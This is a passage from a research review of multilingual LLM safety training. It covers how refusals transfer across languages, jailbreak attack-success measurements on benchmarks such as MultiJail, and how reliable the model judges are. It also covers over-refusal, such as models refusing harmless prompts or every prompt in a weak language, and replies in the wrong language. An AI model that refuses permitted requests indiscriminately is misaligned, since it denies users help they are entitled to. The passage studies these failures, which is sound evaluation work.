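The contrast with random pathways is convincing, particularly in Qwen3. Oddly, replacing all of a language's safety pathways in Qwen3 raised attack success on AdvBench-x only to 82.7%, less than replacing the shared subset did. The size of the effect therefore doesn't reliably measure how much each part contributes. Miao and colleagues also found that languages sharing more pathways with English were safer, but those languages probably have more training data too.

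The selection procedure kept neurons that matter for refusals and excluded the ones that matter most for ordinary queries. Harmless text would mostly activate the excluded neurons, so training on it would give the safety pathways little direct training. Alignment in earlier layers could still help by making harmful Swahili prompts activate those pathways, but Miao and colleagues did not test this. They trained the pathways on translated harmful prompts with safe answers. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced average attack success over English and four other languages from 3.8% to 0.2% on AdvBench-x and from 12.3% to 2.3% on MultiJail.

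### An experiment that would decide

The missing experiment would compare training with no parallel prompts, harmless ones and harmful ones, each with and without English safety training. The starting model should be able to follow instructions but have no safety training. An ordinary chat model such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already refuses in English, so it could not serve as the condition without safety training even if the extra DPO were left out.

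The harmless prompts should match the harmful ones in number, length, languages and translator. They should also be requests, so that the comparison doesn't confuse the effect of harmfulness with the difference between requests and statements. If alignment on everyday text fails to carry refusal across languages, a second harmless set worded like harmful requests would show whether the failure comes from the lack of harmful intent or only from the lack of similar vocabulary.

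Some test languages should not have any parallel prompts in training, whether harmful or harmless. The model should also start out unsafe in these languages, as Qwen does in Swahili and Kurdish, unlike in the languages that Bu and colleagues held out. The other test languages should appear in the alignment data but have no safety responses, because a developer would most want to use harmless text in that situation.

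If aligning on harmless prompts, combined with English safety training, raised refusals nearly as much as aligning on harmful prompts did, then alignment on everyday text would be enough to transfer refusal to other languages. If only harmful prompts raised refusals, the effect would depend on the content of the training data. If refusals rose without any English safety training, there would be no trained refusal to transfer, which would suggest another cause, such as damage to the model's ability to answer. Comparing safety training done after alignment with safety training done at the same time would also show whether refusals learned later still spread.

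Each trained model should also be tested in three ways on harmful prompts that were not in its training data. The first test would measure closeness to the English versions after subtracting each language's average state. The second would measure separation by repeating the XSTest comparison. The third would measure action by counting how often the model refuses the harmful prompts that a classifier correctly identifies. Together with refusals of harmless prompts, these results would show at which stage a transfer failed.

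More test prompts would also make the comparison more precise. With Bu and colleagues' 180 prompts and refusal rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two models is about 10 percentage points if the samples are independent. With Wang and colleagues' 572 harmful prompts, it is about 6 points. Bu and colleagues' code and data are public, so the main additions would be a matched set of harmless prompts and a starting model without safety training.

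## Telling a transferred refusal from a confused model

A model that answers every prompt with "I can't help with that" gets a perfect result on all the safety scores in this literature. Suppose a test has *N* harmful prompts in *m* languages. All *N* answers in each language are safe, so the safety rate is *N*/*N*, or 100%, everywhere, and the attack success rate (ASR) is zero. Every language equals the mean, so the variance across languages is also zero. For each prompt, all *m*(*m* − 1)/2 language pairs agree, so

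$$\text{PAG} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \cdot \frac{m(m-1)}{2} = 1$$

A less extreme case, closer to the worry about alignment losses, is the Qwen2.5-7B model that Bu and colleagues trained with English DPO alone, combined with a language detector that sends a fixed refusal to anyone who writes in Bengali, Swahili, Urdu, Pashto or Kurdish. On their main test, this system would have a mean safety rate of 98.9%, a variance of 0.02 (in units of 0.01) and a PAG of at least 0.978. Training with the MLC loss gave 95.9%, 0.07 and 0.970. The system with the detector would score better on all three measures, even though it refuses every prompt in those five languages regardless of content.

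Testing on harmless prompts is the only way to distinguish a model that refuses everything from a good one. The simplest measure is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones, which is zero for a model that refuses everything. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B each complied unsafely with 0.4% of translated harmful prompts, but GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8% of the matching harmless prompts, compared with 3.5% for Qwen3.5-27B.

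### Two judges, two treatments of broken text

A confused model may also produce text that neither refuses nor helps, and the two judges in Bu and colleagues' experiments treat such text differently. For the PKU-SafeRLHF test, GPT-4o receives a list of 14 kinds of harm, from animal abuse to terrorism, and grades the answer from 0 to 10. An answer that avoids them all should score above 5, and a harmful one below 5. The instructions don't define a score of exactly 5 and have no category for nonsense. Broken text contains no harm, which is a reason to score it high, but GPT-4o is also told to give higher grades to answers that follow the user's request and give helpful information.

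The MultiJail judge assigns each answer one of three labels. "Safe" covers refusals and other harmless answers, "unsafe" covers harmful content and direct answers to the harmful request, and "invalid" covers unnatural or irrelevant text. The ASR is the share of all answers labeled unsafe, so an invalid answer lowers it as much as a refusal does.

One of Bu and colleagues' baselines shows how widely the two judges can disagree. After they retrained Qwen with MPO, it gave safe Swahili answers to only 8 of the 180 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, yet its Swahili ASR on MultiJail was 0.3%, or one prompt in 315. It therefore ranked as the least safe Swahili model in the comparison on PKU-SafeRLHF and the safest on MultiJail. The most likely explanation is that it wrote mostly broken or irrelevant Swahili, which the PKU-SafeRLHF judge graded low and the MultiJail judge labelled invalid.

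The model trained with the MLC loss did well on both tests, with a Swahili safety rate of 92.8% and an ASR of 0.6%. If the first judge does grade broken text low, most of that model's answers must have been intelligible, so broken text probably doesn't explain its results. The model could still be refusing indiscriminately, which would also score well on both tests.

### What happens in Somali

In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) tested four open models on 100 harmful prompts in English and Somali, after checking the translations as a native Somali speaker. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each answer as refused, complied or unclear. Dahir then gave the same models 50 harmless Somali prompts and labelled those answers by hand. All figures in the table are percentages.

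| Model | Harmful: refused | Harmful: complied | Harmful: unclear | Harmless: refused | Harmless: on topic | Harmless: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 60 | 10 | 30 | 4 | 62 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25 | 4 | 71 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 12 | 81 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Aya-23-8B | 5 | 4 | 91 | 34 | 22 | 2 |

If ASR counts only compliance, Gemma (10%) and Llama (12%) score almost the same, although Gemma refused nearly nine times as often. Aya also looks safer in Somali than in English, where it complied with 17% of the prompts. If every answer that is not a refusal counts as a failure, the rates are 40% for Gemma, 75% for Qwen, 93% for Llama and 95% for Aya. Excluding unclear answers changes the ranking again, with Gemma and Qwen both at 14%, Aya at 44% and Llama at 63%, but Aya's rate is based on only nine answers.

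All three counts are valid, but they measure different things. The first estimates how much harm the model does, the second how often it fails to refuse, and the third how it behaves when its answers are intelligible. If a paper gives all three labels, readers can compute whichever count they need. Even "complied" overstates the harm here, since Dahir found only 9 of the 30 compliant Somali answers coherent, all of them from Gemma.

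Aya refused 34% of the harmless prompts and only 5% of the harmful ones, so its Somali refusals clearly don't track harm. Qwen refused 25% of the harmful prompts, but this doesn't look like partial transfer from English, because Dahir also found that it gave no on-topic answer to any harmless prompt. The two sets of prompts were not matched, and every model had an English instruction to be "harmless", which may have encouraged refusals. Still, a model that can't discuss an everyday topic in a language is unlikely to be judging the danger of requests in it.

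Qwen may understand more than it can write. Yang and colleagues report that it averages 43.3% on a translated MMLU exam in Swahili, Bengali and Javanese, well above the 25% expected from guessing. But choosing the right option is easier than composing an answer, and the average doesn't show Qwen's score in Swahili alone.

### How reliable the judges are

Yang and colleagues checked GPT-4o's judgments by hand on 200 answers from Llama-3.1-8B, 20 per language. GPT-4o was right on 96.5% overall and 80% in Swahili, though with only 20 Swahili answers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Translating the answers into English first made GPT-4o slightly less accurate, at 95.5% overall and 75% in Swahili.

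If these errors all came from GPT-4o labeling a fifth of safe Swahili answers unsafe, whichever model wrote them, even a perfectly safe model would have an ASR of about 20%, but Llama with LASA scored 8%. Either most of the errors are unsafe answers labeled safe, in which case the true rates are higher, or GPT-4o judges a trained model's plain refusals more accurately than the untrained model's rambling.

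The original validation of MultiJail is weaker than its agreement score suggests. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 between GPT-4 and human labels. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. But the human labelers and GPT-4 both read Google translations of the answers, so a translation error would mislead them equally. Deng and colleagues also noticed that a low unsafe rate can hide invalid answers. Of the three open models they tested, Llama 2's chat version had the lowest unsafe rate but many more invalid answers than the others.

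Miao and colleagues had people check 1,000 answers in ten languages, and their judgments agreed with GPT-4o's just over 86% of the time on average. They also compared GPT-4o with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. The two agreed on 97% of English answers, 74% of Korean ones and 65% of Swahili ones. At least one of them must have been wrong on about a third of the Swahili answers, but the comparison doesn't show which.

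In a spot check of 74 answers, the labels from Dahir's judge, Claude, all matched Dahir's own. Dahir attributes this to easy cases, since most answers were stock refusals or obvious nonsense, and the check was not blind. Claude also declined to classify 34 of the 800 answers, 22 of them in Somali, so Dahir labeled those by hand. A broader exercise, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), concluded that model judges are a promising baseline but that people still need to check them, especially where the harm is subtle.

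Errors of this size can't explain a rise in Swahili safety from 6% to 93%, but they could easily reverse the ranking of two methods that differ by a few points.

### Refusing because the prompt is unclear

Bu and colleagues attribute some of the refusals to confusion. Discussing example answers from the model trained with the MLC loss, they write that "high uncertainty in language comprehension" leads it to block harmful queries in low-resource languages. They don't report how often this happens.

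If uncertainty about the language triggers the refusal, a harmless Swahili question should trigger it too. Safety stayed intact in the experiment with damaged translations, which is consistent with uncertainty causing the refusal.

Their exam results count against the most extreme version, in which the model refuses every Swahili question. MMMLU-lite includes five of the MLC training languages, Swahili among them, and the model's average over those five fell by 2.7 points, from 51.2% to 48.5%. Refusing every Swahili question would have lowered the average by at least 5 points, even if the model had only been guessing in Swahili before, unless its score in another language rose. This assumes that the model had to write out its answers. If the exam instead compared the probabilities of the option letters, refusals would not show up in the scores. Exam questions also don't sound like requests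 for help with something dangerous, and MMMLU-lite doesn't include Urdu, Pashto or Kurdish.

### Who has tested over-refusal

Neither Bu and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the papers on MPO and self-distillation don't include such a test either. Miao and colleagues tested these requests with XSTest after training their safety pathways, and also counted refusals on MMMLU. The table shows refusal rates in percent before and after training.

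| Model | XSTest | MMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.8 → 0.4 | 0.08 → 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 → 4.0 | 0.00 → 0.56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6 → 5.6 | 0.24 → 0.24 |

The paper describes these rates as low and comparable to the original models', which is fair for Gemma and Llama, but Qwen3's refusals on XSTest more than tripled. The paper doesn't name the languages of the XSTest prompts, but every figure is a multiple of 0.4%, which suggests that it used the 250 safe prompts in the English original. If so, Qwen3 went from 4 refusals to 14. An English test would also provide little evidence about Swahili, where a confused model would be most likely to refuse too much.

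There is reason to expect over-refusal in the weak languages, because Bu and colleagues took all their translated prompts from a safety dataset, so the model learned little about everyday requests in those languages. No published study appears to have measured over-refusal in a low-resource language after training with an alignment or consistency loss.

Suitable tests now exist, but few cover the languages that matter most here. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) introduced MORBench, which has 8,400 prompts in seven languages that only seem toxic. Neuwinger and colleagues note that it leaves out low-resource languages. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asia, includes harmless control prompts and labels answers as safe, unsafe, refused or ambiguous. Some developers already measure both safety and over-refusal. *Command A* (2025), a report on a model for businesses,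 describes how annotators refined translated over-refusal prompts and added more natural ones. In five languages, including Arabic and Korean, no competing model was better than Command A on safety or over-refusal without being worse on the other.

Neuwinger and colleagues' own benchmark, MSafeTemp, covers the most languages, at 60. It builds harmful and harmless prompts from the same template. For example, "How do I make ___ at home?" is harmful if the blank is a nerve agent and harmless if it is soap. This controls for wording, but human raters agreed that a harmless prompt was harmless only 65% of the time. When they disagreed, it was often because a softened or fictional version still read as harmful. GPT-OSS-20B's 31.8% could therefore consist largely of prompts that people would dispute too. The large gap between GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B remains, since both were tested on the same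 prompts.

### The smallest test that separates the explanations

Three sets of prompts in each weak language are enough to tell a transferred refusal from a confused model: harmful requests, harmless requests with similar wording, and everyday requests. Each answer needs the label "refused", "answered" or "invalid". The main explanations then predict different results.

| Explanation | Harmful | Harmless, similar wording | Everyday |
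|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal has transferred | Refused | Answered | Answered |
| The model reacts to alarming words | Refused | Refused | Answered |
| The model refuses the language as a whole | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| The model writes broken text | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |

The everyday prompts are needed to distinguish a reaction to alarming words from refusal of a whole language. A relevant answer in any language should count as "answered", so that a correct reply in English isn't counted as confusion.

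Researchers should run the same prompts on the untrained model and on one trained with English DPO alone. If the untrained model already fails on everyday requests, as Qwen does in Somali, the loss did not cause the broken answers seen after training. If the untrained model answers these requests and the model trained with the loss refuses them, the loss has probably caused the confusion. A speaker of each language should also label a sample of the answers, because model judges are least reliable in the languages where the test matters most.

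The harmless sets need to be fairly large. Llama refused none of 50 harmless prompts in Somali, but its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 6%. With no refusals in 250 prompts, that upper limit would fall to about 1.2%. The published safety tests for MLC fill only the first column of the table, where the first three explanations all predict a refusal.

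## What alignment costs in the other languages

Training a model to treat translations alike can also worsen its ordinary answers. The model may get more questions wrong in languages other than English, reply in English to people who wrote in another language, or give everyone the answer that is right in the United States. Most papers measure only accuracy, usually with a multiple-choice exam.

### Accuracy on translated exams

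Bu and colleagues tested general knowledge with MMLU in English and MMMLU-lite in 14 other languages. MMMLU-lite has 1,425 questions per language, 25 for each of 57 subjects. Five of its languages (Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Japanese and Swahili) were also in the MLC training data. The other nine include French, Hindi and Yoruba. The table shows percentages for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Every version below the second row combines English DPO with a consistency loss. A dash means the paper gives only the overall score.

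| Training | Safety rate | MMLU, English | MMMLU-lite, all 14 | 5 aligned languages | 9 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 76.4 | 55.2 | 51.2 | 57.4 |
| English DPO | 66.4 | 76.2 | 54.6 | 49.7 | 57.3 |
| MLC | 95.9 | 76.3 | 52.7 | 48.5 | 55.0 |
| MLC without the projection | 98.1 | 76.6 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 48.6 |
| MLC with an autoencoder | 83.2 | 76.5 | 47.4 | 43.9 | 49.3 |
| Pairwise cosine loss | 98.1 | 76.2 | 45.9 | – | – |
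| MLC, NLLB translations | 96.8 | 76.3 | 47.8 | – | – |
| MLC, 30% of sentences damaged | 96.6 | 76.4 | 45.8 | – | – |

English accuracy never changed by more than 0.2 points, so testing only in English would not reveal the drop in other languages. The main version of MLC lowered the score in those languages by 2.5 points, of which English DPO alone accounts for 0.6 and the new loss for the other 1.9. With about 20,000 questions, the margin of error on the difference between two models is roughly one point, so the effect of DPO could be due to chance, but the effect of MLC probably isn't. But the paper gives only one score per setting, so we don't know how much the scores would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

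MLC did more harm in the languages it was not aligning. Compared with DPO alone, the nine other languages lost 2.4 points and the five aligned ones lost 1.2. Without the projection, they lost 8.7 and 3.1 points respectively. The MLC loss uses prompts in ten languages, but training changes all of the model's weights, including those that French and Hindi depend on. The nine languages also started with higher scores, which had further to fall. Bu and colleagues' retrained version of MPO showed the same pattern, while SDRRL mainly damaged the aligned languages. Developers should still test languages they left out of the alignment data.

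### Is there a fixed price for safety?

Bu and colleagues explain these results as a trade-off in which a stronger constraint pushes the translations closer together, making the model safer but removing differences that it needs for other tasks. The cosine loss and the version without a projection fit this explanation, since both were about two points safer than the main version and five to seven points less accurate. The autoencoder does not fit, because it produced the least safe of the aligned models and was as inaccurate as the version without a projection.

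Replacing GPT-4o's translations with NLLB's lowered accuracy by another 4.9 points, about twice the drop from MLC with GPT-4o's translations, but did not reduce safety. One possible reason is that a bad translation trains the model to treat two different meanings as the same. If nearly all the prompts come from a safety dataset, a model that confuses one with another may still refuse, but answering exam questions depends on details. The accuracy loss is a drawback for languages with poor machine translation, such as Pashto and Kurdish.

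Every variant in the table scored between 45.8% and 47.8%, while the main version reached 52.7%. Bu and colleagues studied how the weight λ and the temperature τ affect the main version, but they do not report tuning them for the others. Some of MLC's advantage over the cosine loss may therefore come from better settings. A developer who applied MLC to a new model without tuning these settings could well lose more than 2.5 points.

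Multilingual accuracy seems to depend heavily on tuning. It was higher than in the untrained model when λ was between 0.2 and 0.4, but had declined at the safest setting, about 0.8. Using a lower temperature or a layer somewhat before the last also protects accuracy. A developer can therefore probably avoid most of the accuracy loss by accepting slightly less than the maximum safety.

### Why did Gemma improve?

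On Gemma-2-9B, the same training raised the MMMLU-lite score from 49.3% to 54.6%. DPO alone left the score unchanged, so the whole gain came from adding MLC. English accuracy fell slightly, from 74.3% to 73.6%, mostly because of DPO.

Bu and colleagues suggest that Gemma tolerates changes to its representations better because it is the stronger multilingual model. Gemma was safer in more languages before training, but it started almost six points below Qwen on this exam. The gain over DPO alone was also unexpectedly larger in the nine languages without parallel prompts (6.8 points) than in the five aligned ones (2.7 points).

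A general change in how Gemma answers exam questions might explain this better than alignment does. For example, if the untrained model sometimes wrote a sentence where the scoring program expected a letter, any training that made its answers more regular would raise the score without adding knowledge. Similarly, training could lower Qwen's score without removing knowledge if it made the answers less regular. Publishing the share of answers that the program could not read would show whether this happened.

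Even an accurate MMMLU-lite score covers only part of what users need. The test is multiple-choice, so it doesn't measure writing, and it leaves out Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish, three of the languages in which MLC made Qwen much safer. Any loss in Qwen's ability to write a letter in Pashto, for example, remains unmeasured.

### Losses with contrastive alignment

Contrastive alignment mostly improved accuracy in other languages, but Liu and Niehues found two exceptions, both in languages in which the model had received task training.

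The first exception was extracting names from longer passages and returning them in JSON. The researchers trained Llama on this task in English, Portuguese and Chinese and aligned English with Danish and Swedish. Average F1 rose from 82.1 to 83.1 for Danish and Swedish but fell from 83.4 to 82.4 for the three languages with task training. Chinese alone lost 2.2 points. A mismatch in length may have caused the losses, since the English passages averaged more than 150 tokens and the alignment data consisted of short single sentences.

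The other exception was translation with Qwen. In the five languages with translation training, its COMET score fell from 78.4 to 77.6 after alignment, while Llama's stayed at 81.5. Liu and Niehues point out that Qwen's pretraining is less centred on English and that all their alignment pairs included English. If that is the cause, English may be a poor choice of language to align the others with when a model's Chinese is as strong as its English. They also warn that models with weak initial alignment may improve in new languages but get worse in the ones they were trained on.

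These losses are small, and neither experiment involved safety. But they occurred in languages in which the model already did the task well. If safety training had the same effect, refusals would weaken in a language such as Chinese, and an average over many languages could easily hide it.

### Replies in the wrong language

Bu and colleagues say only in a discussion of example answers that their model frequently replies in English to prompts in low-resource languages, and they don't report how often. Their two judging prompts contain nothing about the language of the answer, so an English refusal of a Pashto request could count as fully safe.

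A short refusal in English may do little harm to someone asking how to steal a car, but it matters more when a person writes about suicide in Pashto and can't read the advice to seek help. If the model also answers harmless questions in English, it becomes useless to some of the people the developer was trying to make it safe for. Bu and colleagues don't report whether this happens.

The MLC loss is an obvious explanation for the change in reply language, because identical states at the last layer give the English and Pashto prompts the same first word. However, the model was also trained with DPO, which can change the reply language by itself.

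The best evidence of this comes from *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, which introduced RefusEU, a set of harmful prompts with safe and unsafe responses in 12 European languages. The researchers trained models with plain DPO, without an alignment loss. Their English-only run used 2,889 preference pairs, almost the same number as Bu and colleagues used. They tested each model on 1,400 harmful prompts per language and used a language identifier to count the replies in the prompt's language.

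The paper's trained models started from "abliterated" versions of Meta's chat models, from which other people had removed the direction in the hidden states that produces refusals. The paper describes the smaller starting model as an ablated Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but links to NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated, a community model that may differ from Meta's in other ways. The table shows the percentage of replies in the prompt's language, with means calculated from the rates for all 12 languages.

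| Language | Meta's 8B chat model | Abliterated 8B, before DPO | DPO in English only | DPO in all 12 languages | DPO in all but English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 99.9 | 97.9 | 95.1 | 22.3 | 77.0 |
| German | 100.0 | 88.1 | 44.6 | 56.9 | 28.6 |
| Polish | 100.0 | 91.1 | 75.9 | 79.6 | 82.9 |
| Slovak | 99.9 | 73.8 | 23.4 | 62.5 | 66.6 |
| Slovenian | 98.6 | 87.1 | 43.7 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Latvian | 99.9 | 82.4 | 53.2 | 65.7 | 34.5 |
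| Mean of 12 | 99.8 | 90.9 | 68.2 | 68.5 | 70.1 |

The abliterated model already gave 9% of its replies in the wrong language before DPO, so DPO doesn't explain the whole difference from Meta's model. English-only DPO lowered the mean share of replies in the right language by another 23 points. Including refusals in every language did not prevent the problem, and French was far worse with them than with English data alone. Leaving English out of the training data didn't help much either. But the abliterated 70B model stayed close to 100% in nearly every language with every kind of training.

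The form of the DPO loss may explain why training on French refusals could make a model reply in French less often. DPO widens the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses. That gap can grow while both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster. Since both are in French, some probability may move to answers in other languages. The researchers did not test this.

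After English-only DPO, the 8B model answered German prompts in German half as often, but its average on Global MMLU, another translated version of MMLU, was unchanged at 52.4%.

### How much of this is due to the alignment loss?

The RefusEU results make it hard to attribute all the English replies that Bu and colleagues saw to MLC. Estimating MLC's effect would require the share of wrong-language replies from Qwen before training, after English DPO, and after DPO with MLC, but Bu and colleagues published none of these figures. In the RefusEU experiments, the untrained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters each answered about 96% or more of the prompts in the right language. This makes it less likely that the problem existed before training, although those prompts included no Swahili or Pashto.

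Some safety training may work partly because the model switches to English. After English-only DPO, harmful Slovenian prompts succeeded against the 8B model 2.1% of the time, and it answered in Slovenian only 43.7% of the time. The 70B model always answered in Slovenian, and 19.8% of the attacks succeeded. The two models differ in more than size, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, if a model has learned to refuse in English but has trouble refusing in Slovenian, switching to English could help it refuse. Preventing the switch could then make the model less safe, and the researchers report that enforcing the user's language can reduce safety in the 8B model.

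Widely used models can also refuse in English when the prompt is in another language. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the safest ready-made model in these tests, with attack success below 2% in every language. It almost always gave the same one-sentence refusal in English, and it answered non-English prompts in the user's language less than 10% of the time on average. OpenAI may have considered this acceptable for refusals.

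### Rewarding replies in the user's language

A clearer test of what alignment does to the language of replies comes from Tran, O’Sullivan and Nguyen (2026), in *LaCoMSA*. They used DPO on ordinary requests in English, French, German, Russian and Spanish, and the model itself supplied the preferences. For each prompt, the model wrote ten answers in each language. A Spanish answer then got a reward *r* equal to the average cosine between its middle-layer vector and those of the ten English answers:

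$$r = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \cos(\mathbf{h}_{\text{es}}, \mathbf{h}_{\text{en},i})$$

The idea is that the English answers are usually better, so a Spanish answer with a similar meaning should be good too. But if the model replies to a Spanish prompt in English, that reply may be the most similar of all. LaCoMSA therefore adds a measure of language at the last layer. Let **g** be the answer's vector there, and let **c** be the average vector of ordinary sentences in a language. Then

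$$\varphi = \cos(\mathbf{g}, \mathbf{c}_{\text{es}}) - \cos(\mathbf{g}, \mathbf{c}_{\text{en}})$$

is positive for an answer that looks Spanish and negative for one that looks English. The final reward is

$$r \cdot \sigma\big(0.5\,(\varphi - r)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function. Suppose a Spanish answer has *r* = 0.8 and φ = 0.4, and an English answer to the same Spanish prompt has *r* = 0.95 and φ = −0.4. Similarity alone favours the English answer. With the language term, the Spanish answer wins by 0.36 to 0.32. If φ were only 0.1 and −0.1, the English answer would still win, by 0.35 to 0.33. The correction is therefore fairly gentle and depends on the last layer keeping the two languages well apart. A loss that merged them there, as MLC tries to, would weaken it.

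Tran and colleagues ran two rounds of training on a version of Llama 3 8B, with and without the language term. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's on X-AlpacaEval, a set of translated instructions. MT-Bench is a set of conversations that GPT-4o graded from 1 to 10. The averages include English.

| Training | Right language, X-AlpacaEval, % | Win rate, % | Right language, MT-Bench, % | MT-Bench grade |
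|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6 | 12.3 | 75.7 | 6.20 |
| Similarity only, round 1 | 50.5 | 12.5 | 48.6 | 7.20 |
| Similarity only, round 2 | 20.5 | 6.4 | 45.8 | 6.99 |
| LaCoMSA, round 1 | 87.2 | 18.8 | 85.1 | 7.30 |
| LaCoMSA, round 2 | 90.8 | 19.1 | 88.4 | 7.19 |

After two rounds with similarity alone, the model answered fewer than 2% of the French, German, Russian and Spanish instructions in the right language. The two methods differed only in the language term, so this is strong evidence that rewarding closeness to English can itself cause English replies. The experiment used the middle-layer vectors of answers, while MLC aligns the last-layer vectors of prompts, so the size of the effect may be quite different. Still, the result makes it likely that the alignment loss contributed to what Bu and colleagues saw.

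GPT-4o's MT-Bench grades evidently depended little on whether answers to Russian prompts were in Russian, which is a reason for caution about model judges. The similarity-only model used the right language 30% of the time after one round and got a grade of 8.18, while LaCoMSA used it 71% of the time and got 7.96. GPT-4 penalized wrong-language answers more in its X-AlpacaEval comparisons, probably because the competing answers were in the right language.

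LaCoMSA did little harm to accuracy. After two rounds, the score on a multilingual version of MMLU had risen from 53.5% to 55.1%, and scores on three other benchmarks had fallen by less than one point. It has limits as a remedy for MLC. Tran and colleagues tested it on five European languages with plenty of training data, and they did not measure refusals. The method also requires the model to answer in the right language at least some of the time. If the model answers in Pashto 5% of the time, there is only a 40% chance that ten attempts will include a Pashto answer.

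For very weak languages, translation may be a better option than more training. The RefusEU paper tested a pipeline that translated the task into English with a separate model, EuroLLM-9B, and translated the answer back. In the lower-resource European languages, this made the 8B models' answers more fluent and correct, according to a model judge, even for Meta's original chat model. The 70B model showed no such benefit. The test used only 50 simple prompts per language. Such a pipeline also lets a developer use English refusals without aligning anything.

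### Answers that should depend on the place

A model can reply in the right language and still give the wrong answer for the people who speak it. Han and colleagues give the example of asking for the emergency number. A model that has learned to treat all translations alike may answer "911" in every language.

They measured this effect on Google's Gemma 3 12B with two multiple-choice tests in Arabic, Chinese, Greek, Indonesian, Korean and Spanish. They used Global MMLU for knowledge that is the same everywhere and BLEnD for local knowledge. BLEnD has roughly 20,000 questions per language about everyday life in different countries. They removed phrases such as "in Greece" from the questions, so the language was the only clue to which country was meant, and a model that answered a question in Greek with the American custom got it wrong.

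The table includes Liu and Niehues's contrastive method and CLO, a variant of DPO that trains the model to prefer replies in the prompt's language. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over the six languages.

| Training | Global MMLU | BLEnD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9 | 47.6 |
| Translated instructions only | 59.7 | 46.9 |
| CLO | 60.8 | 44.3 |
| Contrastive alignment | 61.2 | 45.0 |

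Contrastive alignment lowered local-knowledge scores by 2.7 points, more than it raised general-knowledge scores. CLO lowered local-knowledge scores by 3.4 points even though it explicitly rewards replies in the user's language, so training a model to reply in the right language doesn't ensure that the content is right.

The averages also hide large differences between languages and benchmarks. With contrastive alignment, Greek lost 6.1 points on BLEnD and gained 2.2 on Global MMLU. Arabic lost 4.5 points on BLEnD, while Spanish lost only 0.2.

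Fine-tuning on translated instructions alone lost 0.7 points, which suggests that the alignment step caused most of the loss. But Han and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for CLO and contrastive alignment than for the instruction training. Larger updates could account for part of both the gain and the loss.

About 40% of the BLEnD questions include a wrong option that would be correct in the United States or Britain. All three kinds of training made the model choose that option more often when the question was in a language other than English. This supports the idea that the losses pull the model towards answers from English-speaking countries as well as towards the English language.

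BLEnD is an imperfect measure of this loss because its correct answers for Arabic come from Algeria and those for Spanish from Spain, so an answer that suits Egypt or Mexico counts as an error. The drop after alignment is still informative, since every model was tested on the same questions. However, a perfect score would not mean that the model serves all Arabic speakers well.

### Recovering local answers by steering

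Han and colleagues then tried to restore the local answers without further training. They computed a "localising" vector, which is the average difference between the model's hidden states for questions with and without the country's name. While the model answered, they added this vector at layer 28 of 48 and a vector pointing towards English at layer 20.

This raised the CLO model's BLEnD accuracy from 44.3% to 50.9%, above the original model's 47.6%. General knowledge did not decline, with a Global MMLU score of 61.0%. Accuracy also depended on the layer. In the model with instruction training alone, the localising vector by itself gave 54.5% at layer 28 but only 48.1% at layer 20. The models evidently still contained much of the local knowledge but had stopped using it.

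But the same steering helped the original model even more, raising it to 55.4%. Steering therefore widened CLO's deficit from 3.4 to 4.5 points. Han and colleagues conclude that alignment permanently destroys some local knowledge. Their results fit that conclusion, but a vector of a different strength might have worked better on the aligned models.

Steering in this form also gives the model information about the user's country indirectly. An application that already has this information can put the country's name in the prompt, and the main results don't show whether steering would work better.

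Bu and colleagues did not measure local knowledge, so the effect of MLC on it is unknown. Their training prompts all came from a safety dataset and few would have been about emergency numbers, but the lower scores on MMMLU-lite show that the training affects other subjects. Earlier experiments with output consistency losses found mostly small effects on culture-specific answers, so any damage may depend on the loss function and the training data.

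### Laws and harms that a translated prompt misses

The danger of some requests depends on where they are made, just as the correct emergency number does. Denying the Holocaust, for example, is a crime in Germany but legal in the United States. A loss that aligns the English and German versions of a request for a Holocaust denial leaflet trains the model to treat them alike. If the English responses reflect American law or custom, training will spread that standard to every language, which could make the model too permissive in one country and too strict in another.

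A prompt's language is only a rough guide to the user's country. "How can I buy a handgun?" is an everyday question in Texas, but in London it usually concerns a crime, and people in both places ask it in English. Removing the consistency loss would not solve this. It would be better to leave such prompts out of the parallel data and let the model's answer depend on the country, which the user or the application can state.

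Harms that never appear in the parallel data are a harder problem. English prompts translated into Swahili cover the dangers that English speakers thought of, but leave out slurs that exist only in Swahili, rumours that have led to violence in a particular region, and local names for drugs. The localised African-language prompts in Oppong and colleagues' study don't include these harms either, because they reword English requests while keeping their intent.

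The RefusEU paper instead had models write the harmful prompts in each language. One Slovak prompt asks how to break a numbered Slovak law on intellectual property without getting caught, which no translation of an English dataset would contain. Because a model wrote the prompt, the law may not exist in that form. The researchers acknowledge that synthetic prompts may miss cultural details that matter in real use. They also cite earlier work that separated "global" from "local" harms and had people annotate adversarial prompts in eight languages.

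A developer could keep the consistency loss for requests that are dangerous everywhere, such as how to make a nerve agent, and train on local harms separately. Training on local harms needs prompts and responses from people who live in the places concerned, which developers hope to avoid collecting when they adopt a loss that needs only translations.
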